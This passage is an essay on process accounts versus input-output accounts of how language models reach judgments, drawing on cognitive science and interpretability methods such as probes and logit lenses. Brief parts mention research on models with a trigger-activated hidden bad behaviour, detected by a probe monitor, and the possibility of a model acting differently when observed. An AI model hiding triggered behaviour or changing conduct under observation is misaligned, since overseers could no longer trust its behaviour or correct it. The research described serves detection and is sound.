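# How language models reach judgments: process explanations and input-output explanations

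## What a process account adds to an input-output account

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. People often use these models to make judgments, such as marking an essay, flagging a comment as abusive, or picking the better of two summaries. Researchers explain such judgments in two ways. An input-output account describes which answers a model gives to which inputs. A process account describes the steps inside the model that turn the input into the answer. The difference matters in practice because two systems can give the same answers on every test anyone has run, yet work quite differently inside and give different answers to the next input.

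*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A system could answer this question in at least three ways. It could look up the pair in a stored table of answers. It could convert both quantities to metres and pick the larger of 1.10 and 1.20. Or it could apply two rules of thumb, "the larger number wins" and "the larger unit wins", and follow the unit rule whenever they disagree. The rules disagree about 110 cm and 1.2 m, and the unit rule gives the right answer.

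Suppose the stored table contains the top three pairs below and nothing else.

| Pair | Stored table | Conversion to metres | Vote, unit prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m or 3 cm | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 300 cm or 2 m | 300 cm | 300 cm | 2 m (wrong) |
| 137 cm or 1.4 m | no entry | 1.4 m | 1.4 m |

A tester who tried only 5 m against 3 cm and 110 cm against 1.2 m would see all three systems answer correctly. The vote fails on the pair with 300 cm, and the table fails on the pair with 137 cm, but a longer table could include that pair. The whole numbers up to 9,999, each in mm, cm, m or km, make 39,996 quantities and about 1.6 billion ordered pairs, and a table of all those pairs would match conversion on every one. Wrong answers can count against a process, since a system that says 2 m is longer than 300 cm is probably not converting correctly. But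 a run of right answers fits the table, the conversion and many other procedures equally well.

### The two accounts, defined

An input-output account is a function that assigns each input an answer or, for a language model, a probability for each possible answer. It can be a list, a formula, or a sentence such as "the model picks the longer length unless the two are nearly equal". It does not describe anything that happens between the input and the answer.

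A process account breaks *f* into steps. It consists of intermediate states *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, with a rule for how each arises from the input and earlier states, for instance *z*₁ = *g*₁(*x*), *z*₂ = *g*₂(*x*, *z*₁), *y* = *h*(*z*₂). It also includes the claim that the real system passes through corresponding states. Chaining the steps gives back *f*, so every complete process account implies an input-output account. An input-output account does not imply a particular process account, because the same *f* can be broken into steps in indefinitely many ways.

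A process account also predicts what happens when someone changes a system's internal workings. If a system converts to metres, some state in it stands for 1.10 m, and raising that state to 1.30 should change the answer to "110 cm". A voting system has no such state, but weakening its unit rule should change the answer. Different processes also respond differently to damage. Deleting one line from a stored table removes one answer, whereas corrupting the conversion factor for centimetres can cause errors in any comparison between centimetres and another unit.

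Psychologists have used the term "process model" for decades without agreeing on what it covers. When Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, asked 62 researchers which of 116 models of human cognition deserved the name, agreement was poor (a kappa of .27, where .60 is the benchmark for good), although 51 of the 62 thought process models important. The framework they propose has five requirements:

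- **Conceptual scope.** The modeller states what the input, the output and the inner variables each stand for.
- **Intermediate stage.** At least one variable lies between input and output, depends on the input, and helps produce the output.
- **Compatibility.** The steps fit what is otherwise known about the system. For people that means limits on memory and attention; the natural counterpart for a network is what its components can compute in the layers available.
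- **Testability.** The model yields predictions about the intermediate stage as well as about the answer.
- **Separability.** The intermediate stage follows from the input alone, so nobody needs to know the answer first in order to work it out.

Separability is the requirement that studies of language models most easily miss. An analyst might collect a model's answers to thousands of length comparisons and find the weights on "larger number" and "larger unit" that best reproduce them. Because the weights come from the answers, a good fit to them is weak evidence that the model weighs anything. Jarecki and colleagues call a model fitted this way a measurement model, and give linear weighting models of consumer choice as an example. It becomes a process model once something other than the answers determines the weights. They also don't count prospect theory, a formula for how people value gambles,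 as a process model, because it combines subjective payoffs with subjective probabilities without specifying whether the mind transforms the payoffs first, the probabilities first, or both at once.

Process models are not better by definition, because a process model can satisfy all five requirements and still be false, while a plain input-output model predicts the same behaviour well.

### Levels of analysis

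The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) set out the standard levels of such explanations, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level, the computational, covers what the device computes and why. A register adds because addition fits what everyone expects of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level covers representation and algorithm, which for most registers means using Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying method as the register, in a very different physical medium.

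Marr argued that the levels constrain each other only loosely. One computation allows many representations, and even a fixed representation usually allows several algorithms. For the length question, the computational level covers the ordering of objects by length and why training would reward getting it right. The table, conversion and vote explanations are rival claims at the algorithmic level. The parts of the network that carry out the algorithm belong to the hardware level, which later authors call the implementation level.

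A process account belongs mainly to Marr's middle level, the algorithmic level, but that label on its own does little to clarify what a process account is. Of the 38 respondents in the survey by Jarecki and colleagues who knew Marr's scheme, 20 thought the algorithmic level clarified what a process model is and 16 thought it did not.

At the top level, an input-output account can explain a model's outputs as well as list them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned from the training objective alone that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer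 was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The explanation is a good one, and it predicted the errors, but it leaves open how the frequency of "30" in ordinary text affects the count. The model may count correctly and then shift its answer towards the more familiar number as it writes, or it may never count at all, and a repair for one fault would do little for the other.

### Same function, different process

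The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms "weak equivalence" and "strong equivalence", from *What is Cognitive Science?*, describe the difference between input-output and process accounts. A theory is weakly equivalent to a system if it reproduces the system's input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm the system uses to produce that behaviour. For strong equivalence, the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* also requires the same architecture, meaning that both systems build the algorithm from the same basic operations.

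Pylyshyn illustrates the point with a desk calculator. The calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although addition takes the same time whatever the size of the numbers. It is also especially quick with the logarithm of 1. The answers it prints are correct in each case, but they don't explain these differences in speed. An explanation has to describe the calculator's method, including whether some results are already stored in memory.

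The methods for comparing lengths can also be weakly equivalent, in a less obvious way than through an enormous table. In the vote described earlier, the unit rule always won. In a graded vote, each side has a strength, measured in logarithms. When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the number side favours 110 cm with a strength of log₁₀ 110 − log₁₀ 1.2, or about 1.96. The unit side favours 1.2 m with a strength of log₁₀ 100 = 2, because a metre is a hundred centimetres, so it wins by about 0.04. For 300 cm against 2 m, the number side has about 2.18 and the unit side still has 2, so 300 cm correctly wins. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the graded vote gives the same answer as conversion for every pair of lengths, but without working out either length. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish the two methods, even with unlimited questions, if the vote's weights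 are exactly right.

Pylyshyn suggests how to tell two such systems apart without looking inside them. For people, he points to evidence about intermediate states, such as what subjects say while thinking aloud, and evidence about relative difficulty, such as Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment. Subjects memorised a few letters, saw a single letter, and pressed a button to show whether it belonged to the set. Each additional memorised letter slowed the response by a constant amount, which was the same whether or not the letter shown was in the set. This pattern suggests that subjects searched the whole set even after finding a match. Almost any search method would have produced the same yes-or-no answers.

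Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme version of the stored table. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so we can imagine a large team listing every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and storing the list on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. It then looks for conversations that begin with those two sentences and the person's next one, and repeats the process until the hour is up. The machine replies sensibly whatever the person types, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

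He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He did not claim that all intelligent systems must work alike. In another example, Martians behave just as people do but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it mere chauvinism to call them stupid for that. Some philosophers resist his conclusion. The reply *Behaviorism and psychologism* holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Explaining judgments does not require settling this dispute. On either view, the machine example shows that a complete and accurate record of what a system would say to every possible input, within some limit of length, fits both a system that works out its answers and one that retrieves them.

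### Heuristics

"The larger unit wins" is a heuristic, a simple rule that uses part of the relevant information and is often but not always right. The idea comes from the study of human judgment. The best-known example there is take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Researchers who look for heuristics inside networks use stricter definitions, which differ from one another.

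A person asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants may recognise both names and know a few yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each, such as whether it is the national capital, hosts a large trade fair, has a team in the top football league or has a university. Take-the-best has three rules for using these cues. Under the search rule, the person checks the cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue points to the larger city among the pairs it tells apart. Under the stopping rule, the person stops at the first cue that holds for only one of the cities. Under the decision rule, the person chooses that city. If neither city is the capital and both have trade fairs, but only one has a top-league team, the person chooses that one without considering whether either has a university. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses.

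Take-the-best is also weakly equivalent to a method that reads every cue and adds up points. The points method gives a city 4 points for a trade fair, 2 for a football team and 1 for a university, then picks the city with the higher total. Because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, lower-ranked cues can never outweigh a higher-ranked one. The points method therefore always picks the same city as take-the-best, which checks those cues in order and stops at the first one that decides. The two methods can be told apart because people who use take-the-best are predicted to look up fewer facts, and answer faster, when an early cue decides.

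A model's predictions about process can fail even when its predicted answers match people's. The priority heuristic applies a similar ordered search to choices between gambles, and it implies that people choose faster when the search ends early. Jarecki and colleagues report that studies of how people look up the information supported the choices it predicts but not the process. The choices alone would have given researchers reason to think the heuristic described how people decide.

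### One pass through a language model

For a language model the candidate steps have to fit into a forward pass, the computation that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark; some models treat 110 as one token and others as three. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs into the thousands. The vector at each position then goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

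new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

The neurons take the vector as input after the attention heads have added their outputs to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and every component in the network passes information to the others through it.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys computed at that position and each earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at its own position. Heads in the models discussed here cannot use later positions, which limits how a model can answer the length question. At the position of "110", the unit has not yet appeared, so nothing computed there can depend on the fact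 that the length is 1.10 metres. The number and unit can first be combined at "cm", and the two lengths cannot be compared until the other length's unit, "m", has appeared.

Each neuron works within a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, so it responds strongly to some patterns and hardly at all to others. It then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. For instance, a neuron might respond to large numbers followed by "cm" and add a vector that makes one of the two answers more likely.

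After the last layer, the model computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary from the vector at the final position, and converts the scores to probabilities using *p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ). If the prompt ends with "The answer is", these are the probabilities for the first token of the answer. That token may not distinguish the answers here, since "110 cm" and "1.2 m" both begin with 1. Sasaki and colleagues therefore use a more informative measure, the average log-probability per token of each full answer. They subtract one average from the other, and the sign of the difference shows which answer the model favours.

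The additions make voting easy for such a network. One component can add a push towards the left-hand quantity, another can add a push towards the right-hand one, and the final scores reflect the balance. But the same stream can also carry a converted length from an early layer to a later one that makes the comparison, so the architecture allows both processes. A stopping rule fits it less well. In a standard model, every token goes through the same number of layers however easy the question is, so take-the-best's early exit has no direct counterpart within a pass. For the same reason, response times like Sternberg's reveal little about a pass.

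A language model writes one token at a time, adding each chosen token to the text and running another pass over the result. (In practice it stores and reuses most of the earlier computation.) A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may run hundreds or thousands of passes for one judgment, though it can stop sooner when the question is easy. If it writes an intermediate step such as "110 cm = 1.10 m", later passes can use that step through their attention heads. "The process" may therefore mean the work of heads and neurons within one pass, or the sequence of steps across the whole text. The two can differ within a single answer. For example, a model may write out a conversion to metres when a vote in the pass that processed the question has already settled the answer as 1.2 m. Anyone who claims that a model converts to metres has to say which process they mean.

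## What can be learned from answers alone

Outsiders can collect little from most commercial language models except their answers to questions. Psychologists who study human judgment have long had a similar problem, since they can seldom observe the relevant events in a person's brain. They developed ways to learn more from answers than their accuracy, and researchers now use several of these methods on language models.

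### Judges as weighted sums

One old method describes a judge with an equation. The analyst gives each cue in the input a number *x*, multiplies it by a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

*J* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Here *J* is the predicted judgment and *b* is a constant. The analyst chooses the weights that best fit the judge's answers, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. When the judge is a language model, the equation is a simple surrogate model.

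Suppose a model marks essays out of ten, and an experimenter varies only whether the essay has a clear argument (*x*₁ = 1 or 0) and whether its spelling is correct (*x*₂ = 1 or 0).

| Clear argument | Correct spelling | Model's mark | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 3 | 2.5 |
| no | yes | 4 | 4.5 |
| yes | no | 7 | 7.5 |
| yes | yes | 10 | 9.5 |

The best equation is *J* = 2.5 + 5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. It is never wrong by more than half a mark, and it accounts for 97% of the variance in the marks. But the equation adds two marks for correct spelling in every essay, whereas the model adds one mark if the essay has no argument and three if it does.

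The weights are harder to interpret when cues are correlated, as good spelling and good arguments probably are in real essays. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) gives an example in which one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, a second does not correlate with them, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. The standard calculation assigns the cues weights of .80 and −.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman proposed a "relative weight" instead, which multiplies each cue's standardised weight by its correlation with the judgments and divides by the share of variance that the whole equation explains. In the example, the relative weights are 1 and 0. Experimenters who write their own inputs can avoid this problem more easily by varying each cue independently of the others.

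Weighted sums predict people's judgments surprisingly well. Hoffman describes two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and rated them again some days later. The best weighted sum correlated .95 with one judge's ratings and .83 with the other's. Neither judge was perfectly consistent, which limits how well any weighted sum can predict their ratings. After a correction for this inconsistency, the weighted sum predicted one judge's ratings almost perfectly and left about 18% of the variance in the other's unexplained.

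In a third case, a psychologist whom Hoffman calls D rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D described a complicated method in which some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman turned this description into an equation that multiplied scores together and gave extra weight to extreme values. The equation's predictions correlated .88 with D's ratings, while those of a simple weighted sum of the eight scores correlated .91.

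D may simply have been adding up scores and had an inflated idea of his own method, but the numbers don't establish this. As the essay example shows, a weighted sum can account for most of the effect of an interaction between cues. The more complex equation was also only one guess at what D meant, and Hoffman himself warned against arguing from a sample of one.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the process

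Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction would not reveal how a judge thinks. Suppose that *X* + *Y* predicts someone's judgments, where *X* and *Y* are positive scores. Then the square root of *X*² + 2*XY* + *Y*² predicts them equally well, because it is the same quantity. A judge following the first formula would add two numbers, while a judge following the second would also square, multiply and take a root. Both procedures give the same judgments, so the judgments alone can't show which one the judge used. In Pylyshyn's terms, the two procedures are weakly equivalent.

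The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. A chemist may correctly identify a crystal as calcium carbonate, CaCO₃, without knowing whether it is calcite or aragonite, which share that formula but differ in structure. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Hoffman thought that an equation for a judge is like the chemical formula, in that it captures something real and supports predictions but leaves the underlying structure unknown.

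He did not regard this as a failure. In his paper, he used "mental process" to mean the mathematical relation between information and judgment, and he saw no need for a model to resemble anything inside the organism. A reader can accept his argument about equivalent formulas and still want to know what process lies behind them.

Weighted sums can fit language models closely too. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used them to predict the probabilities that models give to words in ordinary sentences. The sums combined three measures: how common the word is, how probable it is after the preceding four words according to counts in a large body of text (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. They tested 1,418 snapshots, taken at different stages of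 training, of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the best fit for each model explained between 86% and 98% of the variance. After the first 128 training steps, the weighted sum always explained at least half.

The fit does not show that a model has separate components for frequency, word sequences and similarity, although Michaelov and colleagues call the three measures heuristics. Common words are more likely to come next, so any system that predicts text well will give probabilities that correlate with frequency. The fit also fell furthest in the largest models, at about the stage when they began to do better on standard tests, which suggests that these models were also using other information.

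Word frequency still has an independent effect after accounting for 5-gram probability. Michaelov and colleagues take this to mean that models give too much weight to common words. That is plausible, but many five-word sequences are too rare for reliable counts, so even a good predictor might rely partly on word frequency.

### Questions on which cues conflict

Two rival explanations can fit a model's answers almost equally well overall if they predict the same answer to most questions. Suppose two cues point to the same answer on 950 of 1,000 questions. A rule based on one cue and a rule based on the other will give the same answers to those 950, so only the remaining 50 can distinguish the rules. Experimenters therefore write questions on which the cues disagree. For example, when a model is asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, the larger number points to 110 cm and the larger unit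 points to 1.2 m.

The method also works for the city question. Suppose one city has a trade fair but no top-league football team or university, while the other has a team and a university but no fair. Take-the-best checks for a fair first, so it picks the city with the fair. A tally that counts every fact equally picks the other city, by two facts to one. If a judge picks the city with the fair on many pairs like this, an equal tally is a poor account of its answers.

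No conflict question can distinguish take-the-best from the points method described earlier, though, because both pick the same city on every pair. Such questions are good at eliminating wrong input-output accounts, along with every process that would have produced the wrong answers.

### What errors reveal

A mistake can be more informative than a correct answer, especially when there are many ways to be wrong. A choice between two options has only one wrong answer, and many faulty rules would lead to it. A grid of nine cells in ten possible colours allows a billion answers, so reproducing someone's exact wrong grid is a much harder test of a proposed rule.

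*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each puzzle, the researchers start with a short computer program that carries out the correct rule. They show a language model this program and a wrong answer that a person or model gave, and ask it to edit up to two, four or eight lines so that the program produces that answer. They run the 15 edited programs that result and keep those whose output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

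This procedure reproduced 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. For models, the figure ranged from 51.5% of errors by Qwen3.5-27B to 62.8% of errors by GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort setting. Many of the mistakes look like cue conflicts in which the solver followed the wrong cue. In one puzzle, the solver should paint the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the first two examples, the least common shape is also the rightmost one, but in the third it isn't. People's most common wrong answer matches the output of a program that picks the rightmost shape.

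The programs behind errors also tended to be short. Because the editing procedure favours shorter programs, LeGris and colleagues ran it on correct answers as a control. On the 56 puzzles that people and every tested model sometimes got wrong, the error programs were 12% shorter than the controls for Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 81% of all the puzzles in its test, and 29% shorter for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, which solved 25%. This fits the idea that weaker solvers use simpler rules. However, the edits could replace or remove lines but not lengthen a program, so the method was less likely to capture errors from overcomplicated rules.

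The study also gives a rough measure of how often Hoffman's problem arises. LeGris and colleagues planted known faults in correct programs and gave their method the 148 wrong grids that resulted. When the method could edit up to three lines, it found at least one program that reproduced the grid in 147 cases, but it recovered the actual faulty program only about two-thirds of the time. Different faults can produce the same grid. For example, one program may recolour too few cells, while another skips a step that fills in the centre. Even when the method finds the right program, that program describes the rule the solver finally applied, and LeGris and colleagues are clear that it does not describe how the solver arrived at that rule.

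### A weight for each moment

When evidence arrives piece by piece, an analyst can estimate how much each piece counted by giving each position in the sequence its own weight. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) did this with seven language models in *Counting on Thinking*. Each model saw one letter per turn of a conversation and had to judge which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the basic version there were 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other, in random order. The researchers filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so that the model saw the whole sequence before answering. Each model answered each sequence twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. Each version of the task had 200 sequences.

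The equation has the same form as the one for essays:

*y* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*x*₄₀

Here *xᵢ* is +1 if the letter at position *i* is one target, −1 if it is the other, and, in a version with irrelevant letters, 0 if it is neither. *y* is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight, because a letter adds one to its count wherever it appears.

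The immediate answers were close to guesses. Xue and colleagues score each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter, so a fifty-fifty guess scores about 0.69 and lower is better. On average the models scored worse than 0.69 in every condition except the two with the widest margins, where one target led by 6 or 8 letters out of 40. The estimated weights help explain this. They peaked slightly at the start, stayed low through most of the sequence, and rose steeply at the end, so the last few letters largely determined the answer. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the weights became nearly equal and the scores improved.

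When answering immediately, the models became more confident and less accurate over ten games in one conversation, even though they were told whether each answer was right. They also gave more weight to the final letter. All seven models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token, so larger models may behave differently.

These results rule out an accurate count as the basis of the immediate answers. Overall accuracy alone would also have suggested this, but the results also show where in the sequence evidence was lost. They don't identify the cause, because several mechanisms could produce the same curve. The model might keep a running count that loses 5% of its total with every new letter, so that a letter 20 places from the end has only about 36% of the last letter's weight (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It might instead keep a count that loses nothing but registers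 early letters more weakly, or hold a good count somewhere and barely use it when it answers. Xue and colleagues therefore treat the weights as a description of how the evidence affects the answer, and don't claim that the weights measure an internal counter.

### The dispute over the priority heuristic

The priority heuristic predicted people's choices better than it predicted how they looked up the information. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006) proposed in *The priority heuristic* that people choose between gambles without trading payoffs off against probabilities. When people can only win money, they first compare the smallest possible gains. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, they take the gamble with the higher minimum. Otherwise they compare the chances of getting the minimum, and take the gamble with the lower chance if the two differ by at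 least ten percentage points. If they don't, people take the gamble with the largest possible gain.

Given a choice between €3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of €4,000, the rule picks the certain money, because the smallest gains, €3,000 and nothing, differ by far more than €400. If the choice is between €5 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of €5,000, the smallest gains differ by only €5, and the chances of getting them differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rule therefore compares the largest gains and picks the gamble. It thus predicts that people avoid risk when a win is likely but still buy lottery tickets.

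Theories that multiply payoffs by some function of their probabilities can predict both choices too. But to multiply, a person needs to combine each payoff with its own probability, whereas the priority heuristic requires comparing payoffs with payoffs and probabilities with probabilities across the two gambles. Researchers can test for this difference with MouselabWeb, which covers each figure with a box that opens only while the mouse pointer is on it, and records which boxes people open and in what order. *Role of process data in the development and testing of process models* (2011) pairs this tool with the priority heuristic in its table of methods.

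*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, 2008) concluded that the heuristic captures some of the variation in how much attention people pay to outcomes, but does not account for how often they move between an outcome and its probability. People who combine the two would be expected to make those moves. Defenders of the heuristic can fairly answer that people have to read each gamble before they compare anything, and that reading would produce such moves as well. But then the search record cannot support the heuristic until someone separates reading from comparing.

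The argument was part of a wider debate about whether people use ordered rules or weighted sums, which Marewski and Mehlhorn (2011) list among the debates that such models had started. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, a 2010 article on the priority heuristic, judged that strict tests had led to a more critical view of this type of heuristic.

Search records would be harder to obtain from a language model that answers in one pass, because it receives the whole question at once instead of uncovering information piece by piece. Evidence about which pieces of information it combines has to come from its internal states or, indirectly, from its answers.

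### Predicting, giving reasons and explaining

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements that people often confuse. Wang drew the distinction for language models that researchers use to explain human decisions. Such a model might read about two gambles, predict which one a person will take, and add that the person dislikes losses.

A model's predictions of a person's decisions can be tested by their accuracy on choices the model has not seen. Readers or experts can assess whether its rationale for a choice is coherent and plausible. The rationale explains the decision only if it tracks what actually generated or shaped it. A system could score well on both accuracy and plausibility while its rationales had no connection to the person's reasons, so showing that a system explains decisions requires evidence that would be different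 if it could only predict choices and produce plausible rationales.

Wang asks anyone who claims an explanation to state what it is meant to identify, such as a preference, a rule or a pattern of attention, and then to choose a suitable test. To test the claim that people dislike losses, an experimenter can change the reference point from which they count gains and losses, and check whether their choices shift accordingly. For ordered rules like take-the-best, Wang suggests using questions where the cues point to different answers. A well-chosen change to the input may be enough to support an explanation without data from inside the head, as long as the test can distinguish the claim from its alternatives.

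The distinction is also useful when the language model is itself the judge, but the explanation must then account for the model's own computation. A reason the model writes for its verdict is only a rationale until other evidence connects it to that computation. Wang separates this case from the one where a model predicts a person's choice, since a written reason could accurately describe how the model made its prediction and still be wrong about why the person made the choice.

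### Should interpretability start from behaviour?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside models, and some philosophers think its priorities are wrong. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, begin with the questions they think matter most, such as whether people can predict, steer and trust a model. Researchers often look inside the network for a state that plays the role of a belief, a desire or an intention. To find beliefs, for example, they train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input, to tell true statements from false ones.

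Friedman and Duede object that a probe's success has too many possible explanations. The probe might be detecting what most people believe, or what experts believe, in cases where those beliefs are mostly true. It also cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. What a person accepts varies with the stakes, whereas belief should respond only to evidence. Telling the two apart in a model would require varying the stakes and the evidence across many situations and observing what the model does.

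They draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by generating an electric field and sensing distortions in it. Researchers had studied this system by applying signals across the whole fish. When they watched fish catching prey, they realised that these signals resembled communication from other fish, and that prey produced much more local ones. They then tried local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

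Friedman and Duede propose studying language models by varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the training, and by looking for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They cite work by Geng and colleagues in which models stated an opinion, debated or read about the topic, and then answered again. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices of action shifted. This finding is directly relevant to how much people should trust the models, whether or not the models have beliefs.

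The best reply is that behaviour should help to set the questions but cannot settle all of them. The fish example supports this, since the researchers eventually found a mechanism inside the animal. Hoffman's problem also applies to severe tests, because no question can be a severe test between two processes that give the same answer to every possible question.

Friedman and Duede could answer that such a difference doesn't matter for trust or prediction, which would be true if the model never changed and testers could cover every situation it will meet. But developers retrain and modify models, and a change that repairs one process may not repair another that gave the same answers. Testers also see only a sample of situations. Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to the next, and they raise the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects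 an observer. A correct process account could support predictions about situations nobody has tested. Friedman and Duede's doubts about probes are still reasonable, because researchers who can read every number inside an open-weight model still have to find out what those numbers do.

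## Reading and changing a model's internal states

Researchers can record every number that an open-weight model computes while producing an answer. They can look for patterns in those numbers, or overwrite some of them and see whether the answer changes. Recording takes less work and usually comes first, but only overwriting can show that an internal state affects the answer.

### Probes

To make a probe, a researcher needs prompts with known labels, such as statements marked true or false. The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and trains the probe to predict the label from the recorded vector. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

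*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the recorded vector, *W* and *b* are numbers set by training, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. The outcome is the probe's accuracy on new prompts. High accuracy proves that a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector is enough to recover the property. Low accuracy proves less, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't reach. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

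A more powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of detecting information already in the model's internal states. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary label. If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the arbitrary ones, its accuracy on the real labels may mostly reflect its ability to memorise.

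Even a linear probe can compute some of what it appears to read from the model. Suppose a model stores the logarithm of the number in "110 cm" (2.04) along one direction and the logarithm of the unit in metres (−2.00) along another. The sum, 0.04, is the logarithm of 1.10 metres. A linear probe can add the two, so it would recover the length perfectly even if the model never converts anything to metres.

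For some jobs this doesn't matter. A monitor, for example, only needs to detect a state, whatever the state does. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They computed a direction from the average difference between the model's states after "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. States on triggered prompts scored higher along this direction than states on normal ones more than 99% of the time. For explaining a model, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends probes as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

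### Projecting layers onto the vocabulary

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

scores at layer ℓ = *W*ᵤ · norm(*h*ℓ)

Here *W*ᵤ is the matrix that normally produces the model's final scores. The output is a ranking of possible next tokens at each layer, which shows the layer where "Springfield" overtakes "Chicago" after "The capital of Illinois is". But middle layers may hold information in a form that *W*ᵤ doesn't pick up, and then the ranking looks like noise.

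The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned map at each layer, trained to make the projected probabilities match the model's final ones. But because of this training, the lens can produce the final answer at a layer where the network has computed only the information needed to reach it. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

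The newer Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used this average to translate a state into the tokens it tends to promote, either next or later in the text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the results were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

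A lens by itself shows that a particular translation of a state favours certain words, but not that the network relies on whatever produces those words.

### Layer-by-layer measures

Researchers can summarise a lens's readings across all layers. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, did this for questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. At each layer, they subtracted the log-probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, and "change of mind" is the wrong answer's largest lead before the right answer overtakes it. If the differences across five layers were −1, −3, −0.5, 1 and 2, the time to decision would be the fourth layer and the change of mind would be 3.

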